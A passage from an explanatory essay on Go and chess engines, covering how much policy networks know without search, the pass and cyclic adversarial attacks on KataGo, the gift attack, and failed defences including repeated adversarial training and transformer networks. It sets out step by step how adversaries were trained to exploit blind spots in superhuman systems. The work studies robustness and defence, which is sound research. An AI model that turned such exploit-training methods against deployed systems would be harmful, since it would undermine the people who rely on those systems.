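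Miłosz and colleagues attribute the pattern to the policy gradient, which can reinforce a move only after it has been played. But self-play would rarely reach the exact positions in the test puzzles, so the network must have generalised from other positions. A simpler explanation is that any modest change to the weights reverses the closest decisions first. In the corrected positions, the wrong move had led the right one by a median of 6.5 percentage points, compared with 24 points where the mistake remained.

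The new mistakes also fit this simpler explanation. The retrained network solved 1,405 puzzles that BT4 had failed, and failed 383 that BT4 had solved. It made no new mistakes in the more than 200,000 positions where BT4's correct first choice had led by over 60 percentage points. However, the corrected moves gained an average of 36 percentage points in probability, far more than most needed to become the top choice. Random drift would be unlikely to produce such large gains, so the training signal probably did favour these moves.

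Such large changes after a short run suggest that BT4 already contained much of what it needed to find these moves. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that the late layers of a smaller Leela network can demote a winning move that earlier layers favoured, and Miłosz and colleagues conjecture that their retraining reverses this effect. The moves that started below 0.05 are better candidates for knowledge that only search provides, although the network may still compute a move internally when it gives that move a low output probability. Retraining corrected none of the 390 such positions, but this result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.8%, and a longer run might achieve more.

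### How much of the gap does this explain?

In a tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues, Leela's raw policy was 566 points weaker than Leela with a 400-visit search. If BT4's gap were similar, a gain of 17 points would close about 3% of it. Braun measured a gap of 1,593 points with much more search and a weaker network, and 17 points would be about 1% of that. In tests by Monroe and colleagues, BT4 gained 92 points without retraining when it chose moves with its value head instead of its policy head.

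On this evidence, the target mismatch explains little of the gap. The position mismatch does not seem to explain much more, since the retraining was meant to correct both at once. The experiment cannot separate their effects, and one mismatch could have shrunk while the other remained.

The evidence against the mismatches as an explanation would be stronger if the run had been longer. AlphaGo Zero's strongest version trained on 29 million games, while BT4's retraining covered about two million positions. The penalty also keeps the network close to the policy it learned by imitation. That alone can't explain the small gain, because the versions without a penalty did no better. However, all of them relied on a value head trained on games with search.

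Miłosz and colleagues tested only one network, which was already very strong. The larger gain in Hex came from a much weaker network, so the position mismatch may matter more early in training. A longer run, with a value head first retrained on games without search, would test the explanation more directly. The retrained network still misses the mate in four in nearly a fifth of the test set, and the longer run would also show whether a single evaluation can find these mates.

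## The pass and cyclic attacks on KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained two programs that beat KataGo, although a novice can beat either one. One gets KataGo to pass too early, but the program stops winning once KataGo searches a few dozen positions per move. The other captures a ring-shaped group of stones, and it won most of its games even when KataGo used ten million visits per move. Both exploit errors in KataGo's network, so comparing them shows what kind of error search can correct.

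### The rules involved

In Go, adjacent stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to the group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by occupying all of them. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is alive, meaning it cannot be captured, because the opponent would have to fill both eyes at once. A group is dead if it cannot avoid capture, even while its stones are still on the board.

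A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player then gets one point for each of their stones on the board and each empty intersection that only their stones surround. White gets 6.5 extra points for moving second.

Human players agree which stones are dead and remove them before counting the score. The Tromp–Taylor rules, which Go programs commonly use, skip this step. The version in these experiments removes a stone only if it lies in territory that the other player would keep even after passing on every turn. All other stones count as alive, and an empty area that touches both colours counts for neither player.

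### Training against a fixed victim

The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position and read its outputs, but they did not use its weights. KataGo, the victim, did not learn during the attack. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The adversary's small network started from random weights and needed about a fiftieth as much computation per evaluation as KataGo's. It trained much as AlphaZero does, except that it played against KataGo instead of itself. It learned only from positions where it was to move, because otherwise it would have learned to imitate KataGo.

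An adversary that starts with random weights loses every game to a strong opponent and has no wins to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore trained the adversary against early, weak snapshots of KataGo first, and moved to a stronger one when the adversary's win rate passed a threshold, initially 50%. For the cyclic attack, they then raised KataGo's search step by step to 131,072 visits.

The adversary also needed a different tree search. In self-play, the search can use one policy network for both sides because both sides really are the same player. Adversarial MCTS uses a different rule for each side:

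- At the adversary's turns, it uses AlphaZero's PUCT rule, with priors and values from the adversary's network.
- At the victim's turns, it draws a move at random from the victim's policy network.

Suppose the adversary considers a trap that wins if the victim overlooks it and loses if the victim answers correctly. An ordinary search will concentrate on the correct answer once it finds it, so the trap's value falls towards −1. If the victim's policy gives the correct answer a 5% probability, adversarial MCTS values the trap at 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 and plays it.

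This version treats the victim as a raw policy, even if the victim searches. A "recursive" version runs the victim's own search at each of its turns in the tree. This models the victim more accurately but takes a lot of computation. With 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for the victim, each move could take about 2.5 million evaluations.

### The pass attack

The first adversary trained only against KataGo playing without search. After 20.4 GPU-days, or 0.13% of the computation used to train the KataGo network Latest, it won 1,047 of 1,048 games against Latest's raw policy.

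The adversary secures one corner of the board and scatters stones across the rest, where KataGo builds what looks like a large territory. A human player would call the scattered stones dead and KataGo far ahead. Under the Tromp–Taylor rules, however, KataGo gets no points for the empty areas those stones touch until it captures the stones. KataGo's raw policy passes instead of capturing them. The adversary then passes too, ending the game, and wins on points.

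Wang and colleagues examined 250 of these games. KataGo passed and lost in 247, and won the three in which it did not pass. After its last move, its value head always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. On average, the network predicted a win by about 135 points when it was one move away from losing by 86.

A single network evaluation can judge these positions correctly. Just before the end, the adversary's much smaller network predicted the final score with a typical error of about 2 points, compared with about 223 for KataGo's. The adversary had trained on thousands of such games. Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo misjudged the positions because they differ so much from those in its self-play. Its errors therefore probably come from a lack of examples rather than from the limited computation in one pass.

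Even a small search stops the pass attack. When KataGo used eight visits per move, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%. The recursive version, which models KataGo's search correctly, still won 88% of games at eight visits, but only 8% at sixteen. Neither version worked at 32 visits. The search has to look only two moves ahead, to KataGo's pass and the opponent's. Those passes end the game, so the search uses the true score under the rules instead of the value network's estimate.

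Much cruder attacks worked on a KataGo network from about a quarter of the way through training. Without search, it lost every game to an opponent that placed stones at random and passed whenever that would win. When the network searched with four visits per move, the random player had little success.

To check that passing was the cause, Wang and colleagues added a rule that forbids KataGo from passing while it has a legal move outside its own secure territory. The adversary then lost all 1,600 test games. The rule hardly changed KataGo's normal strength, since the defended version won 456 of 1,000 games against the undefended one without search and 461 of 1,000 with 2,048 visits. But it created a new weakness in positions where either side would lose stones by moving in a certain area and should pass instead. The defended KataGo had to move and lost its stones, and another adversary learned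 to set up such positions.

### How the ring is built and captured

Wang and colleagues then repeated the attack on the defended KataGo. Training took 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of Latest's computation, and produced an adversary that wins by capturing a cyclic group. The diagram shows the idea in its simplest form, with X for the victim's stones, O for the adversary's and dots for empty points:

```
. O O O O O .
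O X X X X X O
O X O O . X O
O X X X X X O
. O O O O O .
```

The X stones form a ring around two O stones, and other O stones surround the ring. The empty point inside the ring is the only liberty of both the ring and the two O stones. If O plays there, it captures all twelve X stones. If X plays there first, it captures the two O stones and the fight continues. In real games both groups have more liberties, and the victim has many more chances to escape.

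Wang and colleagues describe one game in detail. KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move, and the adversary played White:

1. **Moves 1 to 9.** White opens badly, and KataGo soon puts its own chance of winning above 90%.
2. **Move 20.** White starts a small square of four stones in one quarter of the board. By normal standards the square is dead. Elsewhere White plays close to the edges and leaves the centre to Black.
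3. **From move 74.** White uses the "dead" stones to begin an encirclement. Over more than a hundred moves it surrounds Black's stones in the top left, while Black connects them into a loop.
4. **Move 189.** White makes the capture unavoidable. Until then, Black could have saved the ring with a simple move and won by a huge margin. Someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found it.
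5. **The last 109 moves.** Black loses the ring and never recovers.

KataGo misjudges the ring so badly that, for most of a typical lost game, it estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate then falls sharply, often only one move before the capture. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, notes that the estimate can stay high for many moves after KataGo's position can no longer be saved.

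The adversary tends to win or lose by a large margin, because it gives up most of the board to build the ring. In a sample of games against KataGo at ten million visits, published as *Cyclic attack*, it won six games by 89.5 to 167.5 points and lost two by 127.5 and 282.5 points.

### Why search does not catch it

| KataGo's visits per move | Pass attack wins | Cyclic attack wins |
|---|---|---|
| no search | 99.9% | 100% |
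| 8 | 15% (88% recursive) | – |
| 16 | 8% (recursive) | – |
| 32 | none | – |
| 4,096 | – | 97.3% |
| 1 million | – | 82% |
| 10 million | – | 72% |

When KataGo played without search, the cyclic attack won all 1,048 games against the defended version and all 1,000 against the undefended one. At 4,096 visits, it won 95.7% of games against the defended version and 97.3% against the undefended one, so the attack does not depend on the rule about passing. At ten million visits, a single move can take more than an hour on a high-end home computer.

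The two lowest percentages come from only 50 games each. The true rate could be from about 69% to 91% at one million visits, and from 58% to 84% at ten million. These percentages may also overstate how well search protects KataGo. At one million visits the adversary lost nine games, but in five of them it had reached a winning position and then made a mistake. Wang and colleagues tried the recursive version in these five positions, and it found the right move in all of them, though one took 100,000 simulated visits. If the adversary had won those five games, its win rate would have been 92%.

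The cyclic adversary models KataGo as a player without search, but still beats it when KataGo does search. So in the positions that decide these games, thousands of search visits seldom change KataGo's play enough to prevent a loss.

This happens because the search evaluates unfinished lines with the same value network. If that network rates the ring as safe, the search wrongly scores every line that stops before the capture as a win. It scores a line correctly only if the line reaches the capture or comes very close to it.

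Such lines are rare because the policy network also guides the search. When all moves have similar estimated values, the search divides its visits roughly in proportion to the priors. If a capture needs two adversary moves with priors of 1% each, and the victim's reply in between is the expected one, about one visit in 10,000 follows that line. A third such move makes this about one in a million. Real priors vary, but each extra move with a low prior multiplies the search needed.

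Changes in the adversary during training support this account. At about 220 million training steps, it regularly beat Latest when Latest played without search, mostly by capturing large groups that KataGo could still have saved one move earlier, but it won almost no games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. It did not consistently beat KataGo with search until nearly 500 million steps, when its traps took at least three moves to close.

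A higher win rate for KataGo could also mean that search makes it less likely to form rings, not better at judging them. To rule this out, a Go expert on the team took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and found the last position in each where it could still have won. KataGo then searched these positions for longer:

| Visits | Positions where it chose a winning move |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
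| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

So search improves KataGo's judgement of rings, but slowly. These games came from an earlier adversary that had trained only against victims with up to 256 visits. The final adversary sets deeper traps. Against ten million visits, its captures came on average 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance, compared with 6.4 in the earlier games. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with one million visits. With a billion visits, it still chose a losing move in all five.

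The pass error is therefore largely a case of search-only knowledge, while the cyclic error is a blind spot that the network and the search share. This distinction depends on the number of visits, since a large enough search would find the capture. For rings, search can miss it even with more than a billion visits.

The adversaries in the table also had different training. The pass-adversary never trained against a victim that searched, so a better one might beat a victim that uses more than 32 visits. The rule that two passes end the game would still help KataGo, but in an earlier attack on a different program, that rule was not enough to save the victim.

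### A passing trick that survived search

In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained an adversary against DeepMind's own version of AlphaZero. Their adversary also used AlphaZero's policy network to predict AlphaZero's moves during search. In Go, it learned to beat AlphaZero no matter how many visits AlphaZero used, although it took longer to find the weakness when AlphaZero used more visits.

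The winning method was again a passing trick. The adversary kept playing until the board was almost full, and then both players passed. AlphaZero predicted a win until the end but lost under the computer scoring rules. Its value network rated the losing pass at 1.0, a certain win. In one position, a longer search lowered the estimate to 0.23, much closer to the truth, but AlphaZero still passed because the pass had already collected so many visits while its value looked high.

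In the version published in 2022, Timbers, Bard and colleagues tested two AlphaZero agents whose value networks were trained differently. With 800 visits per move, the adversary won about 20% of games against one agent and 40% against the other. The agent that was easier to exploit was the stronger player, winning about 77% of the games between the two agents.

They then trained an adversary in stages against 1, 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 visits, which raised its win rate to around 90%. Wang and colleagues read the published curves as showing a win rate of 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 visits. On either reading, training against a gradually stronger search makes the attack much more effective. Wang and colleagues also trained their cyclic attack this way, but not their pass attack.

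The AlphaZero victim's strength is uncertain because it never played KataGo or a human. Wang and colleagues estimated its strength through three chains of other programs, and their estimates ranged from about the level of the world's top 300 human players to slightly above the best. Their own experiments used a stronger victim, since KataGo with 4,096 visits is clearly superhuman in normal play.

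### What happens inside the network

David Wu, KataGo's creator, thinks the network misjudges rings because it counts liberties by passing information from stone to stone, without detecting when the information has returned to where it started. For a line of stones with three liberties, the count would stop at three, but for a ring it could go round again and reach six, then nine. The network would then treat a ring that is close to capture as very safe. Rings are rare in normal games, so the mistake would seldom lead to a loss in self-play.

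Wang and colleagues looked for signs of the error in Latest's activations. They compared pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones, which completed a ring in one position and left a gap in the other. The difference did not affect the liberties, the safety of any group or the best moves, and it changed the score by at most a point. Yet many KataGo networks evaluated the two positions very differently.

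The activations for the two positions were similar in layer 25, but in layer 26 two or three of the 256 channels (grids with one activation for each point) differed across the whole board. The same channels differed when Wang and colleagues compared Latest with a later KataGo network that had trained on ring positions. The difference was fainter when the ring was safe anyway, and it disappeared in a control pair where the ring was already broken in both positions.

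This is good evidence that these channels respond to closed rings, but not that they cause the mistake. The study covers only a few positions, and it did not test whether changing the channels improved KataGo's judgement. The two networks also begin to diverge before layer 26, most clearly from around layer 21, so the error may start earlier.

The result also gives little evidence about whether the right answer exists anywhere in the network, because a channel can distinguish a ring from a broken ring without indicating whether the ring is about to die. The researchers knew which positions to compare because the adversary had already exposed the weakness. Someone inspecting the same activations on ordinary games would have had little reason to single out these channels.

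### Other programs and human players

Without further training, the cyclic adversary won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero, an open-source Go program, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. Leela Zero searched up to 40,000 positions per move, and ELF OpenGo up to 80,000. The adversary was at a disadvantage because its search still used KataGo's network to predict their moves. Even the best human players almost never beat either program, so a few wins by such a weak player suggest that all three programs share the weakness.

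A human attacker did much better. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and could carry it out without a computer. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot then available on the online server KGS. He also beat it after giving it nine free stones at the start, enough of an advantage for a professional to beat practically anyone. He used the same method to beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. Other people have since used it against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

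The human wins rule out an explanation based on an exact pattern of stones, like the faint noise that can make an image classifier mistake one object for another. A person can learn the general plan and adapt it to a new opponent without ever querying its network.

The adversaries are poor players. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat the cyclic version by 36.5 and 65.5 points and the pass version overwhelmingly. A public bot running the cyclic adversary played more than 2,300 games on KGS and settled at about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. Its search used KataGo's network to predict human moves, which may have lost it some games. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human players would help much, because the adversary is often weak even against other versions of KataGo.

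So an amateur beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateur. An Elo scale cannot represent all three results. KataGo's rating describes its results against ordinary opponents well, but it does not show that a beginner-level program could beat it.

### Is the pass attack only a scoring trick?

Many Go players would say KataGo really won the games it lost to the pass attack. The adversary's scattered stones were dead, and in a game between people both sides would have removed them. On this view, KataGo passed sensibly, and the computer rules gave the win to the wrong side.

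Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under rules it had trained on. The network receives the rules as part of its input, and this scoring method was at least as common in training as any other. Wu estimated its share at a few percent of the training data, or perhaps 10% or 20% ignoring differences that do not matter here. KataGo also has settings that make it pass earlier, as people do, but the researchers had switched them off.

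The reply establishes that KataGo made a mistake in the game it was playing, but not that training gave the network many chances to learn about large territories with scattered dead stones. The objection is probably right that such positions were rare. The pass attack is therefore minor evidence about Go strategy. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay on the attacks, calls exploits that work only against little or no search uninteresting. But such exploits are among the clearest cases available for separating what the network knows from what search adds. The cyclic attack avoids the dispute because it wins by capturing stones, which counts under any scoring rules.

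### Do positions that never arise matter?

Rings of this kind hardly ever appear in normal games, so misjudging them is arguably not a real flaw. Wang and colleagues criticize an earlier attack on similar grounds. In that attack, Lan and colleagues made KataGo play badly by adding two chosen moves to a position, which gave it a game history that it would not have produced itself.

The cyclic attack does not have this problem. It starts from an empty board and uses only legal moves, and KataGo's own replies help build the ring. Self-play left the error in place because the position is rare, but an opponent who knows about the error can make the position common. Go programs are meant to play opponents who are trying to win, so they need to handle the positions an opponent can force.

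The objection is stronger as a claim about KataGo's normal strength. KataGo still beats the best humans at ordinary Go, and the attack doesn't lower the quality of its moves in familiar positions. Its strength in ordinary play also explains why the weakness stayed hidden for so long. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo as an opponent and analysis tool since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before their adversary.

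## Attempts to train the cyclic weakness away

In December 2022, KataGo's training began to include examples of the cyclic attack, with about 0.08% of self-play games starting from hand-written positions based on the adversary's strategy. This protected KataGo against the original adversary, but researchers kept training new adversaries that won with rings of a different shape. This suggests that KataGo did not misjudge rings only because it had rarely seen them.

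In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences: positions added to KataGo's training, nine rounds of alternating attack and defence, and a transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network. Their adversaries used adversarial MCTS with 600 visits per move, as in the original attack. The table gives the main results, with Wang and colleagues' earlier ones in the first two rows. The last column compares the adversary's total training computation, including that of any earlier adversary it started from, with the victim's.

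| Victim | Attack | Victim's visits | Adversary wins | Adversary's training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 (no defence) | original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
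| KataGo, May 2024 | cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | cyclic, ninth round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | cyclic, ninth round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

(The original attack's cost is 10% here, not the 14% that Wang and colleagues gave, because Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo's own training took more computation.)

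### KataGo's added positions

KataGo already used this method for other weaknesses. About 14% of its self-play games start from positions that self-play would rarely reach. Some of these positions come from the "Flying Dagger", a difficult opening sequence that early versions misplayed. Adding them eventually corrected the mistake.

Wang and colleagues found that the original cyclic adversary's win rate against KataGo's raw policy had fallen from 100% to about 6%. They then continued training the adversary against the KataGo network of May 2023. After about 1,150 more GPU-days, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

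Meanwhile, online players found other kinds of ring that KataGo misjudged. These positions were added to its training, and the share of games starting from rings grew to a few tenths of a percent. The total training data KataGo had generated since the change grew 3.3-fold between May and December 2023. Tseng and colleagues fine-tuned the May adversary for another 1,098 GPU-days, and it won 65% of games against the December network at 4,096 visits.

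This adversary built nearly the same shape inside the ring in every game, whereas the original adversary varied it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the added positions blocked many other versions of the attack. If so, the defence partly worked, even though one remaining version was enough to win most games.

In February 2024, KataGo's training also began to include positions from the new adversary, and by May that adversary's win rate against KataGo at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned the May 2023 adversary against the May 2024 network. The fine-tuned adversary learned to build a larger, oblong ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits. The fine-tuning took only 293 GPU-days, and the win rate was still rising when they stopped.

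The adversary that used the larger ring also beat the December network in 35% of games at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for the adversary trained specifically against that network. The lower training compute therefore doesn't mean that KataGo had become easier to beat. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier run was slow because it went through a long series of opponents and happened to settle on a ring that was hard to improve.

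A human player who knows how to beat one of these attacks can almost certainly beat the others, because the same defense works against all of them. The stones inside the ring have few liberties, so the victim can capture them before it loses the ring. KataGo learned to handle the rings it trained on, but much less of that skill carried over to other rings.

People can also carry out the newer attacks without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December network at 512 visits with the first of the two new rings. With the larger ring, he beat it at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

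### The gift attack

One of the adversaries trained against the December network won without a ring. Tseng and colleagues started it from an early version of the original adversary, one that had not yet learned the cyclic attack, to encourage it to find something different. It learned to make KataGo give away two stones:

1. KataGo adds a stone next to one of its own, although the adversary can capture both.
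2. The adversary captures the two stones with a single move.
3. KataGo needs to capture one stone back, but this would restore the board as it was before the gift. The "positional superko" rule, which prevents endless repetition, forbids any move that recreates an earlier board position.

The adversary arranges the stones so that KataGo's gift brings one of the adversary's dead groups back to life, which is disastrous for KataGo. The gift is an odd mistake because it would not help KataGo even without the superko rule.

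The network's input marks the moves that superko currently forbids, but when KataGo decides whether to offer the gift, the illegal recapture is still two moves away. A search that plays out those moves would reach the position where the recapture is forbidden, whereas a single evaluation would have to predict that the recapture will be illegal.

David Wu, KataGo's developer, examined the network's raw outputs in these positions and found that they stayed the same when he switched superko rules. He describes the error as a blind spot two or three moves deep in both the policy and value heads. Similar shapes occur fairly often in ordinary games, but there the moves usually come in a different order and the superko rule does not matter. His best guess is that the network overgeneralised from these harmless cases, which would mean it had seen too few positions in which the rule changed the result.

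Wu argues that search fixes the gift error more easily than the cyclic one because the gift error is so shallow. The adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits, but its win rate fell sharply above 1,024. The network and the search therefore both miss the error at a few hundred visits, but at several thousand the search finds it even though the network alone does not.

Pelrine's attempts suggest why the gift attack is hard to adapt to a longer search. He could make it work when KataGo used one visit per move, but failed repeatedly at 256 and 512 visits. The attack requires KataGo to rate the gift highly enough to play it, but not search far enough past it to reach the consequences. The adversary therefore has to balance the value of moves across the whole board. In a cyclic attack, by contrast, the loss can be almost any number of moves away, so a more elaborate trap can defeat a longer search.

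Adding positions from this adversary's games to KataGo's training worked well against it. The adversary then won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. But it had always been specialized, and it won no games against the June 2022 network or the transformer, even when they used only four visits. Wu found that older KataGo networks misjudged the same positions, so the weakness was probably not new. The adversary had probably just learned to set up those positions against one network.

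### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's added positions made up a tiny share of its training, and people had to find many of them. Tseng and colleagues tried a more intensive defence that needs no hand-picked positions. They started with the June 2022 network as the victim and the original cyclic adversary. They trained the victim until its results against the current adversary stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the improved victim. They did this nine times. The victim played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its ordinary play.

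The nine rounds of victim training took 282 GPU-days in total, far less than the 5,114 used to train the adversaries. With 256 visits, each victim soon won more than 95% of games against the adversary it was training on, and it kept beating earlier ones. But it rarely reached 100%, even though the adversaries were playing a weak strategy. The final victim was about 107 Elo points weaker than the original network at 4,096 visits, though still clearly superhuman in ordinary play.

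All nine adversaries attacked rings, but their methods changed from round to round. The second built a very large group inside the ring, while the fourth, fifth and sixth used a small one. The seventh and eighth added fights in which the two sides could keep recapturing single stones. The ninth settled on a small diamond of stones. It won 42% of games against the final victim at 65,536 visits, and 36% against KataGo's December 2023 network, which it had not trained against, at 4,096 visits.

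Tseng and colleagues then trained two more adversaries against the final victim, without using any of the intermediate ones. These won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits. Even when they searched less than the victim, with 64 visits against its 512, these two and the gift adversary won between 55% and 91% of games.

One of the two adversaries exploits a shape called a bamboo joint, in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap. The opponent normally cannot separate the pairs, because if it plays at one of the two points between them, the defender connects at the other. The adversary gets the victim to build a ring containing several such joints, surrounds the ring, and threatens to cut one. The victim makes the usual connecting move, but this fills the ring's last spare liberty, and the victim loses the whole ring. It should instead have captured one of the many adversary stones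 open to capture.

At 4,096 visits, these two adversaries won only 4% and 5% of games. These low win rates are weak evidence that a network is safe, because the original cyclic adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly learned to beat KataGo with search. Either of the new adversaries might have done the same with more training. The final victim can still lose with a long search, since the ninth-round adversary won some games against it at 65,536 visits despite never having trained against more than 512.

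The nine rounds may also have been too short to change how the network judges groups. They added up to about 256 million training steps, roughly 2% of the final victim's total. KataGo's official training used ring positions for much longer but in a far smaller share of games. Neither experiment combined a long training run with a large share of games containing varied rings.

### Defended networks without much search

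The defended networks remained weakest at very low visit counts. Tseng and colleagues found that every victim was still vulnerable at four visits, although KataGo's December 2023 network did better than the others. In the nine-round experiment, the latest victim was always vulnerable at one visit, so the team started the later attacks against a victim using only four visits and gradually increased its search.

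In the ninth round of defence, the victim played against the eighth-round adversary. With 300 visits, it won about 97% of games throughout the round. With eight visits, its win rate rose from 49% to 74%. The network's judgement was already good enough for a 300-visit search to find the right moves, but it was much less reliable with almost no search. In those positions, training had turned part of the shared blind spot into knowledge that the system had only when it searched.

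More training would probably have moved more of this knowledge into the raw policy, because the policy head learns to imitate the search and results at eight visits were still improving. KataGo's own defence supports this, since after months of training on ring positions even its raw policy lost only about 6% of games to the original adversary. Training on examples can therefore teach the raw policy to counter a particular attack, but does not guarantee that it will counter the next one.

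Extra search also helped less than it should against such weak adversaries. Tseng and colleagues measured how quickly each victim's win rate rose as its visits increased, both against the adversaries and against a copy of itself with a fixed number of visits. The defended networks needed more search to beat the strongest cyclic adversaries than to beat their own copies.

### A transformer instead of convolutions

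*Adversarial policies in Go* lists six superhuman programs that lose to cyclic attacks and notes that all of them use convolutional networks. A convolutional network needs many layers to connect opposite sides of a large ring, while a transformer can connect them in one. If convolution causes the weakness, a transformer should not have it.

Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer entirely on its own self-play games, which took 563 GPU-days. They estimated its rating at 3,863 with 32,768 visits, just below the highest rating any human had reached, and at 3,974 with 65,536 visits. It won two of three games against professionals.

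The original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits without further training. After 409 GPU-days of fine-tuning, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The 467% in the table includes the adversary's original training. Fine-tuning alone used about 73% as much compute as training the transformer, so the attack took substantial compute for a victim of this strength.

As a control, the researchers trained a small convolutional network with the same self-play method. It was also highly vulnerable to the adversary trained against the transformer, so the attack was not specific to transformers. Both networks became vulnerable early in training and showed no sign of recovering. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, which suggests transformers may have a slight advantage.

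Tests on smaller boards make it less likely that the transformer fails because its 16 layers are too few to follow a long ring. If depth were the problem, shorter rings should cause less trouble, but the transformer still lost to the attack on a 13×13 board and misjudged a ring that the researchers built by hand on an 11×11 board. Black was winning the 11×11 position, but with 512 visits the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance. Changing one stone to break the ring reduced this to 1.7%. With the ring intact, increasing the search to 2,048 visits reduced the estimate to 6.5%, so search could correct the error here. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem.

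*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a more encouraging result for a network that mixes convolutional and transformer blocks. It compares a ten-block convolutional network with one in which three of the ten blocks are transformers, both trained on a million games between strong human players. Each network played the original cyclic adversary 30 times from each of 24 openings that already contained a ring. The convolutional network lost 70% of these games and the mixed one lost 24%.

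The mixed network was also better at predicting which player would end up owning the stones in a ring. Its mean squared error was 1.07, compared with 2.58 for the convolutional network, on a scale where a completely wrong prediction scores 4.

The mixed design clearly helps with rings already on the board, but Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against it, so its resistance to a new attack is unknown. The pure transformer had also seemed fairly safe until Tseng and colleagues fine-tuned the adversary against it.

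### Why does the weakness exist?

The transformer experiment shows that a network can have the weakness without using convolutions. Convolutions may still contribute to it, since Ju and colleagues' comparison suggests that they make rings harder to judge, at least in a small network.

Wu attributes the weakness to a local rule that the network uses to judge whether a group is safe, which may count a ring's liberties more than once. He suggested that convolutional networks learn such a rule because of their design. A transformer can learn one too, by relying mainly on the links between neighbouring parts of the board. The transformer's vulnerability is therefore evidence against convolution being the sole cause, but a faulty local rule could still explain it.

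The 11×11 position fits Wu's explanation, because breaking the ring with one stone corrected the evaluation. It also fits other explanations in which the ring itself triggers the error. If one faulty rule caused all the losses and adversarial training had replaced it, the networks should have handled new rings too. Perhaps training left the rule in place and added exceptions for particular shapes. Win rates alone can't confirm this, so someone would have to find the rule inside the network.

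Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. A network that plays only against itself faces an opponent that makes the same mistakes. Neither side tries to build and capture a ring, so misjudging one seldom leads to a loss. The Flying Dagger opening is independent evidence that self-play can leave the same gaps in different architectures. The transformer, which trained without the extra positions added to KataGo's training, misplayed this opening in the game it lost to a professional. Early versions of KataGo had also misplayed it.

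Ju and colleagues' results complicate this explanation, because their convolutional network learned from human games and still lost most of the games it played from ring positions. The network was small, so some of those losses may reflect ordinary weakness, but the results suggest that the problem can arise without self-play. Human games also rarely contain such rings, so a shortage of rings in the training data explains both cases better than something peculiar to self-play.

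According to Wu, a shortage of examples could be the cause even though adding examples helped so little against new attacks, because there are far too many kinds of ring for a few examples to cover. Rings differ in size and in whether they contain an eye. The stones inside may be alive, dead or undecided, and each surrounding group may have a different number of liberties. An adversary needs only one combination of these features that the network still gets wrong. Self-play explores many of the corresponding fights between ordinary groups, but what the network learns there does not carry over well enough to rings.

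This would explain why each defence worked against known attacks and failed against new ones. It also suggests a successful defence would need much more varied examples, or a network that generalises better from the ones it has. Tseng and colleagues propose generating attacks with less computation, and training the network against a population of different opponents instead of a single copy of itself. Their nine rounds of training did the second only to a limited extent, because each adversary was fine-tuned from the one before.

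### KataGo's newer networks

KataGo's networks have changed considerably since these experiments. In May 2024 it began releasing a larger convolutional network, which Tseng and colleagues did not attack because they would have had to modify their software. By August 2026 it had also released transformer networks. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement from a website that analyses Go games, reports significantly stronger analysis with the same number of visits, at nearly the same speed. The transformer in the 2024 experiments, by contrast, was slower to train than a convolutional network and weaker for the same amount of computation.

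AI Sensei also reports fewer misreadings of complicated fights, but gives no figures and does not mention rings. No published attack appears to have been trained against the new networks, so it is unknown whether they still have the cyclic weakness. The 2024 transformer's losses give reason to doubt that changing the architecture is enough by itself. The obvious test is to fine-tune one of the existing cyclic adversaries against the new networks, starting at one visit and gradually increasing the search. Against earlier KataGo networks, this took about 300 to 1,150 GPU-days.

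## Chess solutions that a network computes and then discards

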